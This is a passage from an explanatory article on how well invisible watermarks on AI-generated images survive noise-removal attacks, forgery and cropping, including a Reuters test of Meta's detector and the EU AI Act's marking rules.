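$$\text{misses} + \text{false alarms} \;\ge\; 1-\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;W}{2\sqrt{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}\right),$$

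where both terms are rates, $W$ is now the distance between marked and unmarked images, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as the attacker adds more noise. At a moderate setting, the AUC of five subtle watermarks fell to between 0.54 and 0.64. StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, which change images more, stayed at 0.97 and 0.98. Saberi and colleagues describe the changes made by the attack as minimal, but structural similarity for the five subtle watermarks was only 0.72 to 0.75, about as low as for R²BA's visibly degraded images.

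The theorem compares marked and unmarked images after both have gone through the denoiser, but most photographs on a platform never have. A passive detector might therefore still catch these images by recognising traces of the denoiser itself. DTS-Det, for instance, still caught most fakes after a second pass through a generator.

An attacker can also forge a watermark to discredit a real photograph. Saberi and colleagues watermarked an image of random noise and blended it into real pictures, and the detectors then labelled many of those pictures as watermarked. Guo and colleagues' forgery attempts nearly always failed unless they had full access to the detector, but they didn't use the watermarking tool to create a mark they could copy. Any customer of a service that watermarks uploaded images might be able to create one.

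Saberi and colleagues conclude that designing a robust watermark is difficult but "not necessarily impossible". It would have to change the image substantially, resist simple classifiers trained to recognise it, and be hard to copy from one image to another.

### When someone just crops the picture

Cropping alone can make watermark detection fail. In July 2026, Meta previewed a tool that recognises images from its new generator, Muse Image, by an invisible watermark called Content Seal. Meta said on its website that the tool worked even on cropped images. The Reuters journalists Vyas and Davis (2026) reported a test of 40 Muse Image pictures in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*. The tool verified all the originals, but failed to verify 22 of the 40 (55%) after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size.

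With so few images tested, the true failure rate for crops like these could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Even at 40%, a forger who could use any picture would need only two or three attempts on average. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. People often crop pictures this way, for example to make a profile photo, so some images would lose their watermark without anyone intending to deceive.

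If the tool can't verify a picture, it has found no Meta watermark, but the picture may still be AI-generated. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching 90% of cases would still be a great improvement on catching none. That is true for people who post a picture once, but a 90% detection rate is much less reassuring against determined forgers, because each new attempt gives them another chance to evade detection.

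### Generators without a watermark

A watermark detector can't recognise AI-generated images that were never watermarked. Guo and colleagues point out that these include images made before watermarking began and images from public generators that someone has fine-tuned to leave out the watermark. They recommend watermark detectors wherever a watermark exists and passive detectors for the rest.

This gap matters especially for generator-side manipulation, because anyone who can steer or retrain a generator on their own machine can also disable its watermark. A prompt search on a hosted service might fool a passive detector, but the service would still add its watermark. Watermarking therefore offers the most protection against people who rely on commercial services.

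EU law now requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. This duty, set out in Article 50(2) of the AI Act, took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The code is voluntary. The law firm PLMJ lists digitally signed metadata and an invisible, hard-to-remove watermark among its recommended forms of marking. Metadata is information stored in the image file alongside the picture, so a screenshot does not copy it.

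Companies that sign the code also commit to providing a public detector for their marks, according to the press-standards body IPTC (2026). It helps journalists and ordinary users, but it also gives attackers the labels that WEvade's query version needs. Limiting the number of checks per user would slow that attack, but a forger could still find out with a single check whether a cropped picture has kept its watermark.
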